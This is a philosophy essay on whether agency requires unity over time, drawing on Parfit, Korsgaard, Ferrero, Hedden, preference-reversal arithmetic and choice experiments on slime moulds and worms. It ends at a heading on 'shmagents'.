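People can be far-sighted even if the immediate view is true. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, explains that in reinforcement learning the value of an action is a prediction of the total reward that will follow from taking it. The value of tightening a screw can therefore include the expected reward from the finished wardrobe. Sripada thinks planning and deliberation arise from the same basic machinery, though he calls it an open empirical question whether humans work this way.

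The evidence for the immediate view includes experiments, described in *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), in which people choose in two stages and the first choice changes the odds of which options come next. Suppose that going left leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B otherwise, while going right has the opposite odds. If A gives a reward of 10 and B gives nothing, going left is worth 7 on average and going right is worth 3. If the rewards are then swapped, someone who simulates what will follow should start going right. People's first choices in such tasks tend to reflect both the odds of each transition and the rewards at the second stage.

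*Plans, Planning, and Intention* uses these results against Bratman. On his theory, we first settle on an end and then work out the means. But if planning is simulation, we can't find out what an end is worth without considering the means, so we choose both together. This is a good point about many decisions, but it isn't a strong objection to partial plans. The woman may have thought about train fares before deciding to visit her sister and still have left the choice of train until Thursday. The experiments show that people look ahead before they choose, but people could do that and still sometimes store a choice and not reopen it.

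The two views predict different behaviour when values change along the way. If every decision is a fresh comparison, a person should switch as soon as something else becomes more valuable. If intentions have their own stability, she may carry on even when a new comparison would favour stopping.

The case against the immediate view in *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* concerns a costly task that someone has to do before Friday but can put off each day from Monday to Thursday. Delay also increases the risk that something unforeseen will stop her. Suppose that the task is a tedious form. If she has to do it today, the effort weighs 10 with her, but effort on any later day weighs only 8. Let the added risk from one more day's delay count as a cost of 1 on Monday, 1 on Tuesday and 4 on Wednesday. If she chooses afresh each morning by comparing today with tomorrow,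 she does the form on Wednesday:

| Morning | Cost of doing it today | Cost of leaving it until tomorrow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 8 + 1 = 9 | Wait |
| Tuesday | 10 | 8 + 1 = 9 | Wait |
| Wednesday | 10 | 8 + 4 = 12 | Do it |

On Sunday, all the effort is still in the future. Doing the form would take 8 units of effort on Monday, 9 on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday, so she decides to do it on Monday. But the decision helps only if she doesn't repeat the comparison on Monday morning, when she would conclude that she should wait. A stable intention would prevent her from repeating it.

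The conference paper cites psychological studies by Sheeran and colleagues (2024) as showing that people in such situations can plan to act early in the week and then do so. It considers three ways in which reinforcement-learning theorists might explain this:

- Her choices reveal her preferences. If she did the form on Monday, it can't really have been costly compared with her other options.
- She works out that putting things off costs too much in the long run, and adopts a higher-level policy that governs how she makes such choices.
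- She rehearses the early action in her mind. By storing predictions of which situations tend to follow which, she links several steps into a chunk that she can choose as a whole.

The paper rejects all three. In the models it discusses, memory holds general facts and past episodes, which only inform today's choice. The paper argues that resisting the temptation to delay also requires memory to retain a commitment to the future action.

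This argument is convincing against the appeal to revealed preferences. That appeal would fit whatever she did, and it can't distinguish a task she didn't mind from one she dreaded but did anyway. Chunking may explain why she finishes the form once she has started, but not how she resists the temptation to put off starting.

The higher-level policy is a better explanation, but if a policy adopted on Sunday stops her from redoing the sum on Monday, it does much of what Bratman says an intention does. Reinforcement-learning theorists could accept this and say they have explained how intentions work. But they would then be giving up the claim that every decision is about the next step, and the remaining disagreement would be partly about what to call the policy.

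Carruthers (2025) takes an intermediate position in *Decision-Making and Goals*, arguing that pleasure and displeasure are the common currency of all decision-making, but that the resulting goals and intentions are also real. Whether there is a common currency is disputed. The abstract of Sripada's *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* says the idea has gained impressive support over three decades, but reports critics' objections that some routes to action bypass value and that very different psychological systems don't share a currency.

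*Beyond Deliberation* combines the two views. It proposes that an intention filters out conflicting options before the agent works out their value, so she may never consider an option she would have valued highly. The intention can also change while she isn't thinking about it. Someone may commit to a particular job and find months later that the plan no longer motivates her, though she has learned nothing new and never reconsidered it. The paper suggests that memory has gradually changed the plan's emotional pull and made its content more abstract. If she now remembers it as a plan for a certain kind of career, it no longer conflicts with taking a similar job elsewhere, which the original intention ruled out.

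A defender of the immediate view could reply that people learn to ignore some options because doing so usually works out better, so value explains the filter too. That may be how the filter develops. But if the filter then excludes an option without the agent comparing its value, her stored intention still helps to explain what she does.

### A bacterium, a pigeon and a person

In Ferrero's classification, a swimming bacterium is at most a simple continuous agent. It persists over time, and its chemistry keeps a record of the past few seconds, but that record affects only whether it tumbles now. Ferrero (2008) imagines an agent that, like a bacterium, moves at each moment towards a higher concentration of glucose. This agent gets steadily closer to the source without aiming to reach it.

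The pigeon is also a simple continuous agent, though it can string together many more kinds of action. Ferrero thinks it plausible that most or all non-human organisms belong to this class. If some bird turned out to store food because it foresaw the winter, we would have to move that bird to another class, but the classes themselves would stay the same.

A person can show every form of agency except the purely momentary one, and she can switch between them within a morning. She may stroll round the garden without thinking about where she is going, then go indoors and plan a kitchen that will take a year to build. If she also signs her will, she makes a plan that she knows she won't be alive to carry out.

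## Must an agent be unified over time in order to act?

The young Russian nobleman who signs away his future estate is an agent, and so is the older man who wants to keep it. It is less clear whether they are one agent or two, or whether either could act without being part of a longer life. Philosophers who think agency requires unity over time usually point out that nearly everything people care about takes longer than a moment. Their opponents reply that people decide and act only in the present, however long their projects take.

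### Parfit on what makes someone the same person

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological connections. Anomaly (2008) explains in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that the psychological connections hold when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps a belief or desire. Parfit calls having these direct links "connectedness", which comes in degrees because there can be more or fewer links. "Continuity" consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Suppose a woman at 50 remembers a lot about being 20, and at 80 remembers a lot about being 50 but almost nothing about being 20. At 80, she is continuous with the 20-year-old but only weakly connected to her.

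Parfit calls connectedness and continuity together Relation R. On his view, personal identity is Relation R plus uniqueness, meaning that only one person has this relation to the earlier one. He imagines a machine that scans your body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. If the machine destroys the original, many people would say that you have travelled. If it leaves the original unharmed, the replica has the same psychological connections to you, but it and the original can't both be you. Parfit concludes that Relation R is what matters in survival, and that uniqueness usually adds little.

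Parfit concludes that as the psychological connections weaken, it can be rational, though not required, to care less about one's distant future. The young nobleman in his example asks his wife to regard her husband as someone else if he ever loses his ideals, but Parfit warns that the phrase "successive selves" suits only cases with a sharp break. He therefore doesn't claim that an ordinary person is a series of momentary agents. But his view makes it reasonable to ask why she isn't, since on that view no deeper fact unites her.

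### Korsgaard's argument from projects

Korsgaard accepts Parfit's metaphysics for the sake of argument and replies that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as lasting agents. She had argued that a person is unified at any one time partly because she has only one body to act with. The body also lasts, but Korsgaard admits that this isn't enough, because a series of agents could occupy it, each unified at its own moment. She argues instead from what people choose to do:

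1. Most of what matters to us takes time. This is true of careers and friendships, and even a habit of taking exercise makes sense only if you expect to be around later.
2. Whoever chooses such a thing has to think of herself as the one who will carry it through.
3. So in choosing it, she already regards herself as one agent over time.

This reverses the usual order of explanation. As Korsgaard puts it, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

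Korsgaard considers describing a life as cooperation between successive agents in one body, but she finds this misleading because it assumes that the present agent already has reasons that don't depend on the later ones. When you choose, you needn't identify with something present. Suppose a student gets up at six because she is training to be a doctor. Without the later years, she would have no reason to get up. Korsgaard adds that even a trivial action takes you some way into the future, and she concludes that the idea of a "merely present self" has no clear content for an agent.

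Thomas Nagel imagined a society that replaces each person over thirty with a new replica every year. Korsgaard counts such a series as one unified person, because it could still pursue a career and keep its friends. She also gives some psychological connections more weight than Parfit does. In her view, you can remain the same person through a drastic change if you brought it about, for example by taking a drug to become braver, but you may not if a surgeon makes the same change without asking you.

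### Regarding oneself as one agent and being one

The argument supports less unity than Korsgaard wants. Anomaly points out that friendships and projects rarely last a lifetime and can survive great changes in the people involved. A six-month project requires an agent to be unified for six months, and reaching for a cup requires unity for a second or two.

Anomaly also objects that how people see themselves when they deliberate doesn't settle what they are. Someone making a choice may be unable to think of it as the effect of earlier causes, but it may still be one. Korsgaard answers that the practical standpoint is as legitimate as the theoretical one, from which we explain and predict what people do. Anomaly replies that, if so, Picasso at 75 both is and isn't the same person as Picasso at 25. Korsgaard could say that each claim is true only from its own standpoint, but he thinks we could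 then never say how things really are.

He considers a milder version of her answer, based on an example of Robert Nozick's. A mother hears strong evidence that her son has committed a terrible crime. The evidence makes it rational to believe he is guilty, but the belief would be so painful that it may be rational for her to avoid it. If believing in one's own unity is like this, the belief may be useful, but Parfit could accept that without changing his theory. Deliberation also relies on ordinary facts. Green (1999), in *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity*, notes that you can't be the same agent in three months if you have no perspective on the world by then.

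Korsgaard has a better reply than Anomaly allows. She compares a person to a state. People who live in the same territory become a state by adopting a way of settling conflicts and making decisions together, and nobody needs to find a further entity behind the procedures. Similarly, a person may create her unity by deciding and following through, in which case it is neither a hidden fact nor an illusion. But the founders of a state have to act before the state exists. If people make themselves into unified agents by what they do, it seems they can act to some extent without that unity.

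It isn't even clear that everyone who deliberates has to regard herself in this way. Anomaly gives the example of a man diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, who may think of the future patient as only partly himself and still decide what to do now. A person signing her will expects someone else to carry it out. So step 2 is too strong, because a planner only needs to expect that something will carry the plan through. The argument also doesn't apply to a pigeon, which acts without any view of itself.

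### Does binding the future pay, or make new activities possible?

Ferrero argues from activities, not from how people must see themselves. He asks what planning agency, which he calls the "diachronic will", is good for.

On what Velleman calls the instrumental view, the capacity to stick to a decision is useful. A dieter who expects temptation could get all the fattening food out of the house, but Edward McClennen, who wrote about "resolute choice", observes that she could achieve the same thing with less effort by simply sticking to her decision. Velleman's cognitive view is that people want to know and understand what they are doing, and that deciding in advance helps to satisfy this desire.

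Ferrero holds that planning makes unified activities possible, and he calls this the constitutive view. His main example is a conversation in which people give reasons. A speaker has to fit what she says to her earlier claims and answer the other person's challenges, and she may have to take something back. In a thought experiment Ferrero adapts from William James, twelve men each say one sentence of a twelve-sentence paragraph, in order. The whole argument is spoken aloud, but none of the men is making it. If anyone reasoned through it, it was the person who wrote the paragraph, while writing it.

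Ferrero requires a person's selves at different times to share a standpoint, so he thinks McClennen's account falls short. McClennen treats the dieter's earlier and later selves as bargainers who each benefit from the deal, whereas the selves in a truly unified activity have a common aim.

An instrumentalist might say that conversations and cathedrals are just more things people want, and that the diachronic will is still useful because it helps people get them. Ferrero answers that without a diachronic will, nobody could even form the aim of building a cathedral, so it can't be just a means of satisfying desires people would have had anyway. This is a good answer, but it leaves open how much of the activity's value comes from its unity and how much from the finished cathedral.

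The example of the twelve men is less decisive than it looks, because it changes two things at once. There are twelve speakers instead of one, and none of them understands the whole paragraph. Suppose instead that each man listens to the sentences so far, sees where the argument is going and works out the next step himself. The twelve men would then really be reasoning together, even though nobody had settled the paragraph in advance. It seems that the men need to share an understanding of the argument, but don't need to be one person.

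Even if Ferrero is right that holding a conversation and building a cathedral require the diachronic will, he hasn't shown that every agent needs it, and he doesn't claim to. Someone without it could still scratch an itch or follow a path, so she would be an agent, though her life would lack many of the activities people value most.

### Hedden's time-slice rationality

Some philosophers deny that even rationality requires unity over time. Brian Hedden holds that, for judging whether someone is rational, the relation between two time-slices of one person is no different in any important way from the relation between time-slices of two people. Dizikes (2026), in *Using reason, again and again*, quotes him as describing "me now, me yesterday, me next year". Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, states two principles:

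- **Synchronicity.** What attitudes you ought to have at a time doesn't directly depend on what attitudes you have at other times.
- **Impartiality.** In working out what attitudes to have, you should give your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Hedden begins with a physicist, Fickle Frank, who accepts one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while a hall of physicists who disagree does not. Hedden thinks the contrast is misleading. The physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, and if they shared the same evidence, they ought to agree. Frank's evidence doesn't change, so at most one of his opinions can fit it. He is irrational at the times when he holds an opinion that doesn't fit, and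 we can explain this without a rule against changing his mind.

Hedden's main argument uses puzzle cases about identity. A standard rule called conditionalization says how to revise your degree of confidence in a hypothesis H when you learn some evidence E:

new P(H) = old P(H given E).

Suppose that Pre is 80% confident that her team won last night if this morning's newspaper shows the captain smiling. A teletransporter then destroys her body and creates two duplicates, Lefty and Righty. Lefty sees the newspaper, which shows the captain smiling. If Lefty is the same person as Pre, the rule requires her to be 80% confident that the team won. If she isn't, Pre's confidence places no constraint on hers. Philosophers disagree about whether Lefty is Pre, but Hedden says we only need to know what evidence Lefty has now to know what she ought to believe. He concludes that the requirements of rationality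 shouldn't mention personal identity.

One could try to save the rule by replacing identity with Parfit's Relation R. Hedden objects that Relation R comes in degrees, and he doubts that anyone can write a precise formula for how far a weakly connected person's earlier confidence should constrain later confidence. He also asks why Relation R should matter at all, since it isn't evidence about who won the match.

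His second argument doesn't rely on science fiction. Being rational means thinking sensibly from your own perspective, which consists of your present mental state. The past can affect what you ought to believe only through what it has left in your mind, such as memories.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, extends the view to action, holding that what you ought to do depends only on your present mental state and that your options are the decisions you can make now. A series of actions over several years isn't an option at any moment, so the series itself can't be rational or irrational. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, discusses a nobleman who gives money to liberal causes when young and to conservative ones when old, so that the gifts cancel out. On Hedden's view, this series may be unfortunate without being irrational. Hedden compares stable intentions to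 a good memory, which is good to have but not irrational to lack.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Hedden's 2015 book *Reasons without Persons* tests this on one of Hedden's own examples. A student wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist. If she keeps switching, she will never get her degree. Hedden wants to say that she is irrational at particular moments, but the reviewer points out that on any given day, her choice of subject fits her wish to graduate. The reviewer suggests that she may merely be indecisive.

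Other critics think that some requirements apply directly to what happens over time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* gives a test for such a requirement, which is whether someone could violate it without violating any requirement that applies at a single time. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity (2016)*, Hedden replies to Abelard Podgorski, who argues that mental processes such as reasoning take time and that we can judge them rational or irrational. Hedden grants that there may be requirements on reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on what to think at each moment. White (2017) argues that past choices can constrain what it is rational to do now in a way that isn't derivative. On his account, the constraint can come from a plan that it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, even if the person never adopted a plan.

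Lenman objects that action differs from belief. The aim of belief is truth, and a belief can be true at a moment, so it makes some sense to assess beliefs one moment at a time. But people act in order to live well or to improve the world, and nobody has a good life at a single moment. Hedden could answer that an aim can concern a whole life even if someone has the aim now. His account of rationality would then still depend only on the present, but each time-slice would have aims that extend far beyond it.

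The student acts every time she fills in a form to change her subject, whoever is right about rationality. Hedden's view removes one possible reason for saying that agents must be unified over time, that rationality demands it, but it doesn't show that a time-slice is an agent in its own right.

### Are a person's temporal parts agents?

In *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?* (2020), Alexander Dietz asks whether a person's temporal parts are themselves agents with reasons for action. A temporal part is a stretch of a person's existence, such as her twenties or the next five minutes. If the part covering her twenties is an agent, then an agent can last for less than a whole life, but that agent would still last for a long time.

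The idea may seem to produce too many agents. When a woman presses a doorbell, the temporal parts of her that last for the present minute and the present hour appear to press it too. This needn't be absurd, since she also touches the doorbell by touching it with her finger, and we don't conclude that there are two rival touchings. She might likewise act through a short temporal part. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden accepts a similar result about identity at a single time, that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought.

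A temporal part of a person isn't an agent just because the person acts during it. A five-minute part may consist entirely of sleep. A part that contains both a decision and the movement that carries it out has a better claim to be an agent than one that contains only half of the movement. On this view, the parts that count as agents are long enough to do something.

Galen Strawson's *Against Narrativity* (2004) concerns how people experience themselves. Strawson describes himself as "Episodic". He knows he is a human being with a past and a future, but he doesn't feel that the self he experiences now was there in the more distant past or will be there in the more distant future. He also has no sense of his life as a story.

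If Strawson's report of his experience is accurate, people can act, and act well, without thinking of themselves as Korsgaard says they must. She could reply that he shows how he regards himself in practice whenever he accepts an invitation for next month. That is a fair point about what he does, but it changes the argument. It requires only that his actions fit together over time, whether or not he has any sense of being one self throughout. Strawson's experience doesn't count against that requirement, because a person can keep an appointment without feeling that he is the same self who made it.

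### Carrying out an earlier decision

If one part of a person makes a decision and a later part carries it out, the later part may seem to be only following orders. Suppose you decide at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch, and at noon you go and buy one. If you just do what you decided, your morning self appears to be in charge, but if you think it through again at noon, your earlier decision didn't settle anything.

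Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, consider several solutions to this puzzle. Velleman and Sarah Paul say that a decision gives your later self a new reason to follow through. Paul argues that going back on decisions weakens your ability to rely on them. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that you would then be buying the burrito partly to protect that ability, although you chose it because it would be delicious. They add that new reasons can be coercive, as when a robber gives you a reason to hand over your wallet. Ferrero suggests that an earlier decision can give you a reason not to reopen the question, unless you are now in a better position to deliberate. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that this treats your morning self as an expert adviser, and that at noon you probably know better what you would like to eat.

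They think there is no puzzle, because you made the decision and are now acting on it. The puzzle seems real only because it combines two incompatible ideas. Deciding for yourself requires the same agent to exist at breakfast and at noon, whereas being manipulated by your earlier self requires two agents.

They also argue that acting on an earlier decision resembles acting on one you have just made. Suppose your wedding ring falls into a cold, deep pool and you dive in after it. To avoid giving up, you keep telling yourself that you must get the ring and refuse to think about whether to stop. You shut out your present deliberation, as someone does when she sticks to last night's resolution. Moreover, every action takes time. When you walk to the library, your intention has to last until you get there, and the burrito case differs only in taking longer.

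A supporter of time-slices can't avoid this by making the agent shorter-lived. Nefsky and Tenenbaum point out that deliberating, or being guided by one's own judgments, takes more than a moment. A momentary slice could be autonomous only because of how it relates to earlier slices.

Their account seems right about the burrito. It is less helpful about the nobleman, because it assumes that the same agent is present throughout and takes no position on what makes it the same agent. A follower of Parfit could say that the young man and the old one are only weakly connected, so carrying out the young man's plan is less fully the old man's own doing. Nefsky and Tenenbaum would reach a similar verdict, because they say that someone who still acts on her earlier overall preferences after changing them isn't acting autonomously. Neither verdict implies that the old man is any less of an agent. Only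 a lasting agent can decide something for her own future, but it doesn't follow that every agent must make such decisions.

### Two years on a book

Suppose a woman spends two years writing a history of a canal. In the first spring, she cuts a passage about tolls because she plans to discuss them in the last chapter. In the winter, she finds the work dull but carries on. In the second autumn, she writes the last chapter and includes the discussion of tolls.

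We can describe this as one agent's action. She decided to write the book, kept the intention and carried it out. This explains why she cut a good passage in the spring, and why her work in the winter was her own project rather than a task someone else had set her. It also lets us say that she was writing a book even on a morning when she only checked a date.

We can also describe writing the book as cooperation among about 730 day-long slices of her. Each slice inherits a manuscript, some notes, and most of the previous day's memories and intentions, and adds a little. This description better explains why she needs an outline, and why nothing she does in the spring can guarantee that she will finish. It also works better for puzzle cases. If a teletransporter makes two duplicates of her after the first year and each writes a different second half, we can trace both books to the same first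 year without deciding which duplicate is her. If she dies and a colleague finishes the book from her notes, the work passes to the colleague much as it passed from one slice to the next, though with fewer shared memories.

This cooperation makes sense only as the pursuit of a shared aim, not as an exchange of favours. As Anomaly observes, a later self can't repay an earlier one, because the benefit would have to travel back in time. The slice that puts up with a dull day in December gets nothing in return from the slice that finishes the book, so both must want the book to exist. The slice that cut the passage about tolls also had to expect later slices to share this aim and remember the plan. That is close to what Korsgaard meant when she denied that an agent could have a merely present self. Ferrero found this common aim missing from McClennen's bargain.

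So if we describe the woman as a series of slices, temporal extension remains, partly in what each slice aims at and partly in the memories and intentions that connect the slices. The change is still real, because these connections can be stronger or weaker, and some can hold between different people. A book needs a long series of well-connected contributions, which usually come from one person but don't have to. If Parfit is right, "one agent wrote it" may just be a short way of saying that the connections were strong and that nobody else shared them.

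The slices also have to last for some time. Typing a 15-word sentence at 40 words a minute takes about 22 seconds, so a one-second slice can press a key but can't type the sentence. When a person presses a key while writing a book, the keypress makes sense only as part of two years' work. But the momentary creature that presses a button because it likes the click also acts, even though its press isn't part of a longer project.

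## Is a system that acts inconsistently still an agent?

Unlike a creature that presses a button and vanishes, one that lasts longer can undo its own work, and people often do. For example, a smoker may quit every Sunday and light a cigarette every Monday. If acting requires unity over time, her smoking may not be an action in the full sense, and the same may be true of much of what people and animals do.

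### How a preference can flip

People and other animals tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experiments suggest that this often produces a preference reversal. The person or animal prefers the larger, later reward while both are far off, but prefers the smaller one when it gets close enough.

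A simple formula with this effect gives a reward's present value as

A / (1 + D),

where A is the size of the reward and D is the number of days until it arrives. Suppose a woman can have either $50 on a certain day or $100 three days after that:

| Days until the $50 | Value of the $50 | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

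Ten days ahead, she prefers the $100. Two days ahead, she is indifferent, and after that she prefers the $50. She has learned nothing new, and the rewards have not changed.

Exponential discounting keeps preferences consistent over time. Suppose that each day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by 0.8. On the day of the $50, the $100 is still three days away and is worth 100 × 0.8³ = 51.2, so it wins narrowly. Ten days earlier, it also wins, by about 5.5 to 5.4. An extra day of waiting shrinks both values in the same proportion, so their order never changes. A less patient person can be just as consistent. If she multiplies by 0.7, she values the $100 at only 34.3 and takes the $50, as she would have planned to do all along.

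### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Theorists of choice over time distinguish three ways of dealing with a flip in preferences. A naive chooser assumes that she will go on wanting what she wants now. Ten days ahead, she plans to wait for the $100, but when the time comes, she takes the $50. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a woman who always means to start saving for retirement after one more small treat, and may never start.

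A sophisticated chooser predicts that her preference will flip. If she can't prevent this, she plans on getting only $50. If she can, she may restrict her later choices, as Odysseus did when he had his crew bind him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Ten days ahead, the $100 is worth about 2.6 more to her than the $50, so she would accept any smaller cost to make sure that she waits. The would-be saver could join a scheme that takes money from her pay and penalises withdrawals.

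A resolute chooser decides to wait and then waits, even though the $50 looks better to her when the day comes. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier argue that this can be rational, because a rational person follows whatever way of deliberating best serves her concerns, even if it sometimes leads her to do something that doesn't. Bratman reaches a similar conclusion about temptation for a different reason. He thinks a planner should, other things equal, avoid changes of plan that she will later regret.

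Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle makes the first of these arguments look less attractive. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You receive the money before the time to drink, so by then you gain nothing by drinking. Gauthier and McClennen say that you should drink the toxin anyway, if you were right to plan to. Many people find that absurd, though they agree that the saver should save.

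Temptation may not call for resoluteness at all. Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman discuss someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never matters, but enough seconds will ruin the memo. She only has to stop in time, and she can do that without deciding in advance exactly when.

These philosophers disagree about what a rational person does, but the naive chooser is acting as much as the other two choosers are. She chooses the $50 because she wants it and knows how to get it. Her case is puzzling only because she still cares about her savings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone too fragmented to have lasting concerns might be bound to choose inconsistently, but she would not be failing any concern of her own. So the naive chooser's kind of inconsistency requires some unity over time. Hedden, who assesses rationality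 one moment at a time, needn't find fault with the naive chooser on either day.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Someone's preferences can also be inconsistent without changing. Suppose that Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar each time to swap a computer for one he prefers. He starts with C and $100. A trader offers him B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, then C for A and a dollar. Alex accepts each offer and ends up with C again, but only $97. Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes devised this argument, the money pump, in 1955 to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. More elaborate versions work even on someone who knows all the offers in advance.

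Warren Quinn imagined a man whose cyclic preferences harm him without any trader exploiting them. The man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week, he may go up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so going up one more always seems worthwhile. At setting 1,000, he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would rather have stayed at 0.

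A money pump works only on someone who acts, as Alex does when he hands over each dollar to get a computer he prefers. The argument therefore gives no reason to deny that Alex is an agent. It does raise a doubt about what he wants, because we can say which computer he would choose from any pair but not which of the three he likes best.

### A slime mould with a third option

Humans aren't the only organisms that make inconsistent decisions. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested the brainless slime mould *Physarum* to investigate whether such inconsistencies come from the way brains process information or are common to all biological decision-making.

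National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes an experiment in which Latty and Beekman offered slime moulds two foods, one with 3% oatmeal in the dark and one with 5% oatmeal in bright light, which harms the moulds. The moulds chose each equally often. When Latty and Beekman added a third food in the dark, with only 1% oatmeal, few chose it, but 80% now went to the 3% food and only about 20% to the 5% food. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational* reports this shift in moulds that had gone hungry.

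The result violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. In their later review, Beekman and Latty say that humans, bees, birds and individual ants violate it too. They conclude that organisms compare the options in front of them rather than giving each a fixed value and picking the highest.

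The inconsistency appears only when we compare what moulds do with and without the third food. The percentages describe groups of moulds, and a mould that creeps towards the darker food isn't doing anything that conflicts with the rest of its behaviour. A mould can move in an entirely orderly way even if its choices would be inconsistent across situations.

There is also evidence of a full preference cycle in the roundworm *C. elegans*. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) put 100 to 200 worms at the centre of a dish, with one attractive chemical at two edges and another at the other two. They then counted where the worms went. At particular doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

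A group can produce a cycle like this even if each member is consistent, because different members may have different rankings. The researchers therefore retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl, and these worms now preferred diacetyl, like the others. The cycle seems to occur because a moderate background of diacetyl made the worms avoid trimethylthiazole, but a background of trimethylthiazole didn't make them any less attracted to diacetyl.

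Such cycles were rare. Of the 243 sets of three chemicals that the team could classify with statistical confidence, 3% formed a full cycle. The worms' choices mostly followed a fairly consistent ranking. In more than 85% of the paired tests, they typically preferred whichever chemical attracted them more on its own.

The mould's behaviour may not be irrational. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) argues on theoretical grounds that an animal getting food as fast as possible can violate both the independence principle and transitivity, the rule that Alex breaks. The food available now can be evidence of what will be available soon. If a poor option may disappear, or a better one may come back, the poor option's presence can matter even to an animal that never chooses it. Nobody has shown that this explains the mould's choices, but it is a reason not to infer a defect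 from the pattern alone.

Violating the independence principle probably doesn't count against being an agent. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants sometimes respect the principle when choosing a new home, whereas individual ants and people often don't. If violations did count against agency, a colony that respects the principle would have a better claim to agency than a person who doesn't. The experiments more plausibly count against the theory that organisms choose by consulting a fixed ranking, and an organism can still choose without one.

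### If action unifies the agent, how can anyone act badly?

Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) argues the opposite, at least for human beings. She thinks other animals get their principles from instinct, but self-consciousness distances us from our impulses, so we have to unify ourselves by choosing. *Book Review. Self-Constitution* (Chappell, 2010) quotes her as saying that "what makes actions good or bad is how well they constitute you."

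In Garnett's reconstruction, her reasoning runs as follows:

1. To act is to make yourself the cause of some end.
2. To be its *cause*, you have to take means that will bring it about.
3. For *you* to be its cause, your movement has to come from you as a whole and not from some force at work in you.
4. It comes from you as a whole only if you choose by a principle that you identify with and would apply again in relevantly similar circumstances.
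5. Someone who identified only with each passing impulse would be "a mere heap" of impulses, with nobody there to act.

This is her version of constitutivism, which holds that anyone who tries to act is already trying to follow certain principles of practical reason. Her 1989 argument relied on our having only one body, but this one relies on the idea of action itself.

People break these principles, which is a problem if an action has to conform to them. Behaviour that violates them would then not be an action, and nobody could act irrationally. When the smoker lights up on Monday, she would either be meeting the standard or not acting at all.

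Korsgaard answers by comparing actions to houses. Sheltering people from the weather is part of what it is to be a house, but a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a bad one. It would have to get much worse before it stopped being a house. Actions can also be defective to different degrees, and behaviour stops being action only when it fails the standard completely. On this account, the smoker still acts, but her action is defective.

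Garnett thinks that the idea of degrees is promising but that Korsgaard's own argument doesn't allow for it. According to steps 4 and 5, either you identify with some principle or you are a heap. To allow for degrees, he says, she changes the subject from whether a person has a constitution to how good it is. The difference is clearest for a state. When a Canadian pundit demands that another country give up its nuclear programme, he speaks for himself, but when the foreign minister does so, Canada has made a demand. For this to be true, Canada needs only *some* constitution, not one that makes its policies harmonious.

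Korsgaard's example of a badly unified person is Jeremy, a student who acts on a series of impulses, each of which undercuts the one before. He sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes out for some air. He goes into a bookshop because a title interests him, but before he finds the book he meets a friend and goes with him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having a beer, in too much pain to study.

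Jeremy gets nothing done, but Garnett asks in what sense he is disunified. He acts all evening on the principle of doing whatever he most wants at the time. Better principles would not necessarily have helped. Suppose that the book is a rare one he has long wanted to give his father, and that he is in love with Neil. He might then have weighed three serious projects carefully at every step and still gone to bed with the same headache.

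"Unity" also has several senses, and a thing can need one without needing the others. Frank Gehry designed his own house in Santa Monica so that its parts clash, but it doesn't follow that the house is defective as a house. Garnett suggests that the richer kind of unity may be like agility, in that lacking it leaves an agent worse off but no less an agent.

He also returns to Parfit's Russian nobleman, whom Korsgaard describes as at war with himself because he treats his future reasons as obstacles. Korsgaard asks why the nobleman can't hold himself to his plan if his wife can hold him to it. But a virtuous person might have good evidence that she will lose her moral judgment in old age, and it might then be her duty to plot against her future self to limit the damage. Chappell makes the related point that being torn at a single time may sometimes be the rational response to a situation.

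Korsgaard could keep the claim that action needs *some* principle and give up the claim that better principles make something more fully an action. That position would be easier to defend, but it would require so little of an agent that Jeremy would count as one.

Even that weaker claim is open to question. Garnett borrows an example from Frankfurt of a mother who has concluded that she ought to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she can't. She endorses her wish to keep this child, though she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons and isn't adopting a rule for other mothers or for other children she might have. It is hard to believe that she isn't acting, or that a mere force inside her has taken over.

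### Could one be a "shmagent" instead?

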